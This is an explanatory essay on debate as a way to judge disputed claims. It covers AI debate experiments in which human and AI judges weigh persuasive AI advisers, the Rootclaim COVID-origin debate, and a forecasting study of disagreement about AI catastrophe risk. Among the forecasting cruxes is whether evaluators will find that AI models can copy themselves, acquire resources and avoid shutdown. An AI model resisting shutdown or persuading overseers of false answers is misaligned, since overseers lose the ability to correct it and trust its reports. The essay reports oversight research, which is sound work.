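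An instructed belief can also be far more rigid than a real one. The sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment were right about 60% of the time before any debate, while the models given a false belief were right between 3.5% and 16.7% of the time in the table above. Part of that difference arises because the researchers wrote the science statements to follow from the general belief. But people also hold beliefs alongside doubts, half-remembered facts and conflicting beliefs, which a sentence in a prompt doesn't supply.

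The researchers tried to change the beliefs of three small open models by altering their internal activity. They identified patterns of activity associated with a persona and restricted the model's activity along them. Combined with written instructions and demographic details, this led the models to choose the statement that fitted their assigned belief 79% of the time. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three models, and their average accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points under every method of inducing the belief. The choice of model mattered more than the method.

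### Juries and votes

Group discussion did not make the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study more accurate. Some of the judges discussed the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator running the discussion. The judges' accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and it was 62.2% after the discussion.

In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to each statement, in effect a second debate. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, which wasn't a significant change.

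The researchers later combined the judges' individual answers into group votes, without having the judges discuss them. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest improvements in the human experiment, and 65.3% was its highest final accuracy.

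Voting accounts for less of that gain than it may seem. Before the debate, individual judges were right slightly less than half the time, and a majority vote among such judges is usually less accurate than a single judge, so voting lowered the accuracy from which the gain was measured. After the debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, so an ordinary vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which means that weighting by confidence changed the final number of correct groups by two.

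Three judges who are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently would reach a correct majority about 67% of the time. The actual majorities were right less often. Judges who find the same false statement plausible, or fall for the same argument, tend to be wrong together, so taking a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy much.

Most of the panels of AI judges consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For each debate, one panel had a majority with the true belief in its instructions and another had a majority with the false one. Panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, which was not a significant difference. Adding more copies with the same induced error can't correct it.

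When the copies discussed their answers in panels of three, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge adopted the majority's answer 53.8% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Minority judges with the true belief were more confident than those with the false belief, but they gave up their answers more often. Irving and colleagues had hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but the false side had no such disadvantage in these panels. Another possible reason, according to the researchers, is that the copies committed more firmly to the false belief, even though the instructions took the same form.

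Mixed panels did better. When the seven judges were a random mix of five different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who held the false belief now gave way more often than those who held the true one. Different models may make different mistakes, which a panel could then correct. But the researchers varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which helped.

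### What the sources and the judges' confidence added

Access to scientific sources alone can't explain why judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources, but the advisers in consultancy had them too, and wrong advisers still persuaded 63% of their judges.

An opponent may have made the sources more useful. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models identify the tactics in the transcripts. The most common tactic was presenting conflicting evidence. Both models found it in about 67% of cases for debaters and between 43% and 56% for advisers. Appeals to emotion were rare. A judge who sees two studies that point in opposite directions knows that one citation doesn't settle the matter, but she still has to decide which study to believe, which usually takes expertise she lacks.

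In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved even though the science debaters had no sources. The size of that improvement can't be compared with the COVID-19 result because the claims, debaters and starting points all differed. Measuring what sources contribute would require running the same debates with and without them.

A judge's stated confidence might also help an overseer decide which verdicts to trust. Rahman and colleagues measured how far that confidence was from the truth with the Brier score, the same average squared error that Jiang and colleagues used for their AI consultants. A verdict given with 90% confidence contributes an error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Debate judges scored 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse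 than 0.25. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

Debate corrected 61.5% of judges who started with a wrong answer and low confidence, but 33.3% of those who started with a wrong answer and high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the highly confident group, though its difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate more clearly helped judges who started out right but unsure. They abandoned the right answer in 11.8% of debates and 40.7% of consultancies.

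In the science experiment, judges with lower initial confidence also gained about four points more from debate, but the difference wasn't significant. Judges' confidence after the debate was a better guide to which verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues checked what would happen if an overseer ignored every verdict below a certain level of confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% with no cut-off, 74.0% with a cut-off of 75 out of 100, and 75.0% with a cut-off of 85. At the higher cut-off, the overseer would have to discard almost three-quarters of the verdicts, and one in four of those left would still be wrong.

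## The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19: disputes about probabilities

Experimenters who test judges on COVID-19 health claims can check each verdict against an agreed answer, but there is none for where the virus came from. Two people still bet $100,000 each on that question and let a debate decide who won.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which estimates how likely disputed events are by putting a number on each piece of evidence and combining the numbers. Before the debate, according to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, Rootclaim put the probability that the virus had leaked from a laboratory at 89%. Wilf offered to bet anyone that Rootclaim's conclusions were right. Peter Miller, a programmer who had never debated before, accepted and argued that people caught the virus from animals at a market in Wuhan. The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes the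 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, held the stakes for a fee of $1,000.

The two sides agreed on two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Miller expected a fair judge to side with him 80% of the time, so he put the chance of losing both votes at 20% × 20% = 4%. That assumes the judges' errors would be independent. Both judges would watch the same presentations, so the risk was probably higher, though on his figures it couldn't exceed 20%.

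The debate had three rounds. Before each one, the debaters shared their slides and answered written questions from the judges. Each round began with long presentations, and then the judges questioned the debaters and the debaters questioned each other for about three hours. The first round covered the earliest cases. The second covered the genetics of the virus, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin spoke for Rootclaim. The third covered how to weigh the evidence.

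Each judge could vote for either side or declare a draw, and both voted for Miller. Van Treuren thought Miller had clearly won the argument about whether the Wuhan Institute of Virology had a virus similar enough to SARS-CoV-2 to have been used to make it. He was sure the institute had unpublished samples, but saw no credible evidence that any of them contained such a virus. He also thought Rootclaim's estimate of a 15% yearly risk of a leak was too high, partly because it relied on very different accidents, such as a 1979 release of anthrax from a weapons plant. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence and criticised Rootclaim's calculations at length. In his own calculation, the early cases at the market counted most.

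Alexander's probability of an animal origin rose from 50% to 90%. People betting on who would win the debate also moved towards Miller, but in a separate betting market on the origin of the virus, the probability of a lab leak fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors in the second market may have thought Miller debated well but was wrong, or may not have watched the debate.

### One rule and different numbers

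The debaters and judges all made calculations using Bayes' rule, although the judges relied more on ordinary reasoning. In odds form, with L for a lab leak, A for an animal origin and E for a piece of evidence, the rule is:

P(L | E) / P(A | E) = P(L) / P(A) × P(E | L) / P(E | A)

P(L | E) is the probability of a lab leak given the evidence E. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds of a lab leak against an animal origin before considering E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how likely E would be after a lab leak divided by how likely it would be after an animal origin. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a lab leak, and the evidence is five times as likely after an animal origin, the new odds are 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, or a 44% chance of a lab leak.

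Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to account for the earlier evidence. One dispute was about the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus infect the airways. The site has an unusual form, with an extra piece in front of its main part. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer would choose the main part and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add the extra piece. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 200 chance of both, but this is correct only if the two choices are unrelated. If an engineer who was testing unusual sites would add the extra piece half the time after choosing the main part, the chance of both is 1 in 20.

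Alexander put everyone's estimates into one table on Astral Codex Ten. In the selection below, numbers above 1 favour a lab leak and numbers below 1 favour an animal origin.

| Estimate | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 4.4 | 80 | 128 | 165 |
| The first known cases were at the market | 1/4,000 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 |
| The virus has a new 12-letter insertion at the furin site | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
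| The institute needed a suitable virus to start from | 1/1,000 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| Final odds, using all the estimates | 1 to 5 × 10²⁰ | 533 to 1 | 1 to 1,302 | 1 to 285 |

The prior odds compare the yearly chance that the institute would start a pandemic, if it had such a virus, with the yearly chance that a natural one would start in Wuhan. Wilf put the yearly chance of a leak at 15% and the chance that a leak would cause a pandemic at 40%, which makes 6% a year. He expected a natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years, with a 1.5% chance that it would start in Wuhan, which makes 0.075% a year. His ratio is therefore 80. Miller also expected a natural pandemic every 20 years, but he put the yearly chance of a leak at 2%, the chance that a leak would cause a pandemic at 33%, and the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan at 3%. These estimates differ from Wilf's by factors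 of 7.5, 1.2 and 2, which together make Wilf's ratio about 18 times Miller's.

Both figures for Wuhan's share are arithmetically correct. Wilf divided the city's population by the urban population of East Asia, and Miller divided it by that of southern China. Miller later said the share could be as high as 10% because Wuhan was a centre of the wildlife trade. The judges could look up the populations in a reference book, but not which region to use.

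Both judges' prior odds in the table favoured a lab leak more than Wilf's did. This is partly because the table's prior odds exclude doubts about whether the institute could have made the virus, which enter later as separate factors. Van Treuren's own calculation included those doubts from the beginning and left out the coincidence of the outbreak being in Wuhan, so it started at about 600 to 1 against a lab leak. Alexander had to fit calculations with different structures into one table and warned that he might have made mistakes.

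### How small differences multiply

Wilf's and Stansifer's final odds differ by a factor of about 690,000. Their estimates for the market differ by a factor of 1,000. The rest of the gap comes from eight other estimates, none of which differ by more than a factor of seven.

| Estimate | Wilf's figure divided by Stansifer's |
|---|---|
| Whether the institute was doing this kind of research | 6.7 |
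| The unusual genetic coding of the insertion | 5 |
| Whether the institute had the tools to engineer the virus | 5 |
| Nobody has found an infected animal | 4 |
| Whether China could have covered up a leak | 3.3 |
| Whether the institute could have grown the virus unchanged | 2 |
| Prior odds | 0.63 |
| The odd form of the furin site | 0.25 |

These multiply to about 690. The last two made Wilf's result less favourable to a lab leak than Stansifer's, but the other six outweighed them. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of five about what tools a foreign laboratory had, with one saying 10% and the other 50%.

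The market estimate was still the most important. If van Treuren had used Wilf's figure for the market and kept his other figures, his odds would have changed from 285 to 1 against a lab leak to 1.75 to 1 in favour. Stansifer's would have fallen to 1.3 to 1 against. If Wilf had used Stansifer's figure, he would have put the probability of an animal origin at 65%. This estimate was therefore a crux for Wilf and van Treuren, and nearly one for Stansifer.

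### Claims that questioning settled

Much of the debate was about premises that could be checked against a record. China had denied that raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses, were sold at the market, but a visiting virologist had photographed them for sale there in 2014.

Wilf also cited people who appeared to have fallen ill before the first market cases. One was a Mr Chen, whom an official report listed as ill on 8 December 2019. Miller said that Chen had gone into hospital that day with a dental problem and caught COVID-19 there on 16 December. Wilf objected that the only source for this was an anonymous interview. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander traced the later date to two hospital doctors and a table in a peer-reviewed paper. That settles the date reasonably well, but Wilf also argued that nobody had found a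 link between Chen and the market, so whoever infected him might have caught the virus elsewhere.

Another claim concerned 92 possible COVID-19 cases from the autumn of 2019, which investigators working with the World Health Organization had found by searching 76,253 hospital records. Doctors then reviewed and rejected all 92, and blood tests on the 67 patients they could trace were negative. The investigators warned that antibodies might have faded in the year before the tests, so these findings don't rule out early infections.

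A third claim came from Connor Reed, a British man in Wuhan who said he had fallen ill in November. After the debate, Alexander compared Reed's interviews and found that he had described a hospital visit of less than a day in one and a two-week stay in another. Wilf still found Reed believable. Barnes and Christiano designed cross-examination to expose contradictions like this.

Miller made a mistake too. He was wrong about which kind of laboratory mouse would produce a particular mutation, and he admitted it during the debate.

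### How likely was it to start at a market?

None of these answers gave the judges the probability that the first known cases would be at the market if the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Miller argued that an infected laboratory worker could have started a cluster anywhere. About one person in 10,000 in Wuhan was a vendor at this market, and the market was only the 1,600th most popular place in the city, according to data from a social network.

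Wilf replied that people don't announce online that they are visiting a seafood market, and that most of the busier places were less suited to spreading a virus. By his count, about half of China's new outbreaks later in the pandemic, when the country had almost no infections, began at markets. Miller said these markets had received infected frozen goods from abroad. A study of the largest such outbreak, in Beijing, supports him. It traced the virus to a stall selling imported salmon. Wilf answered that many other places also receive frozen goods.

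The judges also needed to know how likely an animal origin was to produce the first cases at this market. In comments that Alexander published in his account on Astral Codex Ten, Wilf put the probability below 3%, partly because the SARS virus mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. He thought the probability after a lab leak was at least 1%, which makes the likelihood ratio at least 1/3. If the first cases were almost certain to be at the market after an animal origin, and had a one-in-10,000 chance of being there after a lab leak, the ratio is about 1/10,000. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

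Some of this dispute can be reduced to questions about the historical record. Wilf asked whether anyone had identified markets as dangerous before the pandemic, and Astral Codex Ten quotes scientific papers from 2004 and 2006 that did, although they don't give a percentage. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting crashes among similar drivers, but nobody has a large set of lab-leak pandemics in similar cities from which to count how many first appeared at a market.

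Alexander began his own estimate at 1/10,000. He divided the strength of the evidence by four because the market accounted for perhaps a quarter of the chances for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan. He then divided it by five for reasons unrelated to markets, partly because Wilf was so sure of his position. That left 1/500.

Van Treuren had the same difficulty with the institute's unpublished viruses. During the debate, he suggested using standard methods from ecology to estimate how many new kinds of virus further sampling would find, but neither side produced a calculation he could use. He thought the chance that the institute had a suitable virus was about one in 1,000, then raised it to one in 100 because he found it odd that the institute had not shared its database. The calculation he asked for might have given him a better reason to choose between those figures.

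### Does averaging reward extreme numbers?

In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) wrote that the judges had no way to choose between the two sides' estimates and that "their result was some average of the two". Rootclaim had kept its numbers moderate to allow for mistakes in its reasoning, while Miller had not, so an average would favour Miller.

Suppose one debater gives odds of 20 to 1 for a lab leak and the other gives 10,000 to 1 against. A judge who can't decide between them might take the geometric mean, the square root of 20 × 1/10,000, which gives odds of about 22 to 1 against. If the second debater says a million to one instead, the result is about 224 to 1 against, so exaggerating by a factor of 100 changes the result by a factor of ten. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for exaggeration, scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, wouldn't have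 worked in the Rootclaim debate because nobody knew the answer.

The judges, however, seem to have decided between the debaters on each point, sometimes choosing a figure of their own, rather than averaging the two. The midpoint between Wilf's and Miller's final odds is about a billion to one against a lab leak, but the judges gave 285 and 1,302 to one. Both judges were much closer to Miller on the market, where the midpoint is 1/89, and close to Wilf on the insertion at the furin site. They also gave no weight to several items that Miller had counted strongly, such as where in the market investigators had found most traces of the virus.

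Another part of Wilf's complaint is harder to dismiss. He said he could have argued that the furin site had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally. He instead used a factor of 20 to allow for error, and the judges used 20 and 25. If Stansifer had used a million instead of 20 and changed nothing else, his final odds would have been 38 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. When only one side has reduced its numbers to allow for error, a judge who treats both sides' numbers alike favours the other side.

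Wilf used a DNA example to explain why such an allowance is needed. A match between a suspect and a crime scene might have a one-in-a-billion chance of being a coincidence. But the laboratory may have mixed up the samples, or someone may have planted the evidence. If either happens once in 10,000 cases, the match can't be stronger evidence than about 10,000 to 1.

Alexander accepted this but didn't know how far to take it. Someone could list 100 unlikely reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, such as an asteroid or a mistake in astronomy. Giving each a 1% chance out of modesty would leave only about a 37% chance of a sunrise. He could think of no good reason why Miller's market estimate was wrong, so he had no principled way to choose between adjusting it to one in 1,000 and adjusting it to one in ten.

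Wilf also argued that strong evidence on both sides is suspicious. If the market is 10,000-to-1 evidence for an animal origin and the furin site is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a lab leak, an extraordinary coincidence happened whichever origin is true. A mistake in one of the estimates is more likely. Alexander reduced some of his numbers for this reason, but one can't tell from the argument which estimate is wrong.

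Miller's most extreme slide, which gave odds of about 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak, was a joke at Rootclaim's expense. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one in favor of a lab leak, a figure calculated with no allowance for error. Astral Codex Ten includes an apology to Miller for comparing his unadjusted numbers with Wilf's adjusted ones.

The judges said that the numbers had not determined their verdicts. Stansifer wasn't convinced that a probability calculation was appropriate, but made one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reached a verdict both by ordinary reasoning and by calculation, and was relieved when the two agreed. He thought that such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity". He admitted that he had simply had to pick a value for one of his own figures, a discount for the institute's limited staff and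 money.

Rootclaim blames its loss partly on how it set up the debate. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, and afterwards wanted to replace video with text so that memory and quick answers would matter less. Under Rootclaim's current default rules, the sides take turns writing in a shared document before a shorter live debate, and the judges comment after each turn. That could show a debater early on which estimate the judges are relying on, but there would still be just as few past pandemics to base an estimate on.

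Alexander proposed testing the method by having Wilf train five people to use it, then checking whether they reached similar answers when they analysed the same question separately. This test doesn't require knowing the truth, but five people with the same training could agree and still be wrong. The four people in Alexander's comparison who had bet on neither side gave final odds in favour of an animal origin of between 17 to 1 and 1,302 to 1.

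### Which evidence, and which lab leak?

In 2025, somebody asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about another calculation, by the economist Andrew Levin. Levin had multiplied four likelihood ratios, 2.3 × 20 × 27 × 12, and concluded that the odds were 14,900 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. Gelman answered in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* that he didn't know whether the analysis was sound. He thought the likelihoods were harder to establish than the priors.

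To calculate a ratio, someone has to choose what counts as the data. The last of Levin's ratios, 12 to 1 for a lab leak, comes from the pattern of infections among vendors at the market. The judges in the Rootclaim debate used a ratio of 1,000 to 1 or more for an animal origin, based on the first known cases being at the market. Both calculations use early cases at the same market, but they use different descriptions of those cases and support opposite conclusions.

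The other is that "lab leak" and "animal origin" each cover several possible events, which statisticians call composite hypotheses. The laboratory might have modified the virus, or might have released a wild one it had collected. An insertion like the one at the furin site might, for example, have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a modified virus and a one-in-1,000 chance in a wild one. If half of all possible lab leaks involve a modified virus, the chance of the insertion after a leak is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5%, and the likelihood ratio is about 50. If only a tenth do, the ratio is about 11.

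People who agree on all the biology could therefore still disagree about the likelihood ratio, because it depends on how probable they think each kind of leak is. Gelman added that the technical biology had put him off examining these calculations closely. A judge of this dispute needs to understand both the statistics and the virology, so the debaters looked for people like Stansifer and van Treuren.

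### Evidence since the debate

Soon after the verdict, new documents appeared about research the institute had planned with American colleagues, as did a report of a virus from Shanghai that might be an intermediate between the two earliest strains. Wilf and Deigin said both supported their side, and Miller disputed each claim. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals*, a September 2024 paper in *Cell* reported that traces of the virus clustered in a part of the market that also had genetic traces of animals. This adds evidence about what was at the market, but Wilf had already argued in the debate that investigators took more samples from that area.

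Among the studies Miller relied on was a 2022 paper in *Science*, which concluded that the virus probably passed to people twice. That fits several infected animals better than a single leak. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* has since argued that the paper contains a basic error, and that correcting it makes a single introduction more likely. In Alexander's table, both judges gave the evidence about the two strains a factor of 1, so accepting the correction wouldn't change their totals.

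Weissman (2026) disputes the case for a market origin and considers a laboratory origin much more probable, while Rasmussen Retorts' *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* defends an animal origin. Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* describes the question as unresolved after six years. It reports that the leading scientific view is that the virus came from infected wildlife at the market, but that nobody has confirmed which animal carried it. Rootclaim paid Miller and now puts the probability of a lab leak at 94%, five points higher than before it lost.

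## Forecasters and AI risk: disputes about how the world works

Wilf and Miller argued about a past event, so a lost document or an infected animal could still turn up and help settle the dispute. No such evidence exists yet about whether AI will cause a catastrophe later this century. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 people who disagreed about this question to work on it together for eight weeks. The project had no judge, and the participants had to persuade each other or find out why they couldn't.

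*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 participants. The sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The other group was concerned about AI and included AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of its members.

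Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

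The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise the other person's view and then look for a crux. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six cited governments and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously that spring. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone, which doesn't count as a catastrophe under the definition. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing mistake.

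Such small shifts in belief may be fairly normal. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together on the question that divides them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried this, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, while the forecasters could only exchange arguments about existing evidence.

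### Measuring a crux

For this project, a crux was a near-term event that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, using the rule that the two cases must average out to the person's overall estimate:

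P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Here U is the catastrophe and C is the near-term event.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

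| | Blake | Yael | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the evaluators say yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they say yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they say no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the two possible gaps requires a single probability that the answer is yes. The researchers take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Learning the answer should therefore narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point, or a little under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

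If the evaluators said yes, Blake's and Yael's views would move further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer together only if the evaluators said no.

Even the one-point narrowing of the gap depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' answer is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because it is inconsistent to expect new evidence to lower your own estimate. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

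Some pairs had a better crux. Riley, who was concerned about AI risk, gave their question a 55% chance of resolving yes, while the sceptic Flint gave it 1%. Learning the answer should close 23% of their disagreement, measured on the logarithmic scale. But for the typical pair, no near-term question mattered nearly as much as the Wuhan market estimate did in the Rootclaim debate, where changing that one number would have reversed a judge's odds.

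### Why the gap stayed open

One possible explanation for the disagreement, suggested by critics of the 2022 tournament, was that the two groups hadn't listened to each other or understood each other's arguments. At the end of the 2023 project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. Sceptics could explain, for instance, why an AI system with almost any goal might try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation for the disagreement moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

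Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The groups disagreed about many near-term events, but learning the outcome of any one would usually close only a small part of the gap. A combination of surprising events might matter more, but the researchers never asked what people would think if several happened together.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics expected delays because they thought robots would lag behind software and some important tasks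 would still need people.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The groups' forecasts over 1,000 years were only ten percentage points apart, so much of their disagreement was about when things would go wrong. But those forecasts covered a wider set of outcomes, including disasters that most people would survive, so the small gap doesn't show that the groups nearly agreed about extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

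The wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining differences. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people chose to follow its good advice. Two participants could give dates centuries apart because they answered that question differently.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than they are. Each group therefore placed the burden of proof on the other, and forecasters, unlike courts, have no rules for assigning it.

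Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how this affects the way each group calculates the risk. Sceptics tend to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those.

Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then about 3%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the chance of survival is about 34% and the chance of extinction is about 66%.

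Neither calculation has an arithmetic error, but they can't both be right. The probabilities of extinction and survival should add up to 100%, but the sceptic's 3% for extinction and the concerned participant's 34% for survival add up to only 37%. The other 63% covers futures on neither list, such as one in which humanity dies out in a way the sceptic didn't think of. The sceptic counted all of these as survival, and the concerned participant counted them all as extinction. If each of them made both lists, they would see what they had left out, but they still wouldn't know how to divide it between extinction and survival.

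The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics pointed out that large changes usually take a long time and that past fears about technology, such as the Y2K computer bug, had mostly not come true. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of other large mammals. Wilf and Miller had a similar problem when they compared Wuhan with different regions to estimate the city's share of new pandemics. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the concerned group did.

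Rosenberg and colleagues observed these differences in outlook during the discussions but didn't measure how much of the gap they explained. Some of the best evidence for the differences comes from questions about other people changing their minds. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. One sceptic said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

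Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that if peers whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, there must be new evidence that would convince them too. They don't think the participants meant to copy their peers. The participants didn't make the same assumption about evidence when the other group changed its mind.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one event that both groups thought unlikely seems to have happened already. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematics problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%.

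In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines with several programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

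A panel decides whether AI was "responsible", meaning that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the panel seems likely to say yes.

Williams asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Judging by the 2023 forecasts, neither group would see it as a strong warning. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

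But people don't always react to events as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs within weeks as governments paid more attention to the risk. The groups' final figures of 20% and 0.12% date from 2023, so they can't show whether the proof, or anything else since then, has changed anyone's mind.

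The 2022 tournament, from which the sceptics came, has a longer record. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. AI models scored higher than forecast on several tests, including QuALITY, the set of stories that researchers also used for debates. Superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

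This is some evidence against the sceptics' view that AI would develop slowly. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Their overall scores therefore give little reason to trust one group's estimate for 2100 over the other's.

### What waiting can settle

Waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument either. If no catastrophe has happened by then, a sceptic who gave it a 0.12% chance will have assigned 99.88% to the actual outcome, and someone who gave it 20% will have assigned 80%. By Bayes' rule, that outcome favours the sceptic by only about 1.25 to 1. Earlier events could be more informative, but only if the two sides agree on how to interpret them.

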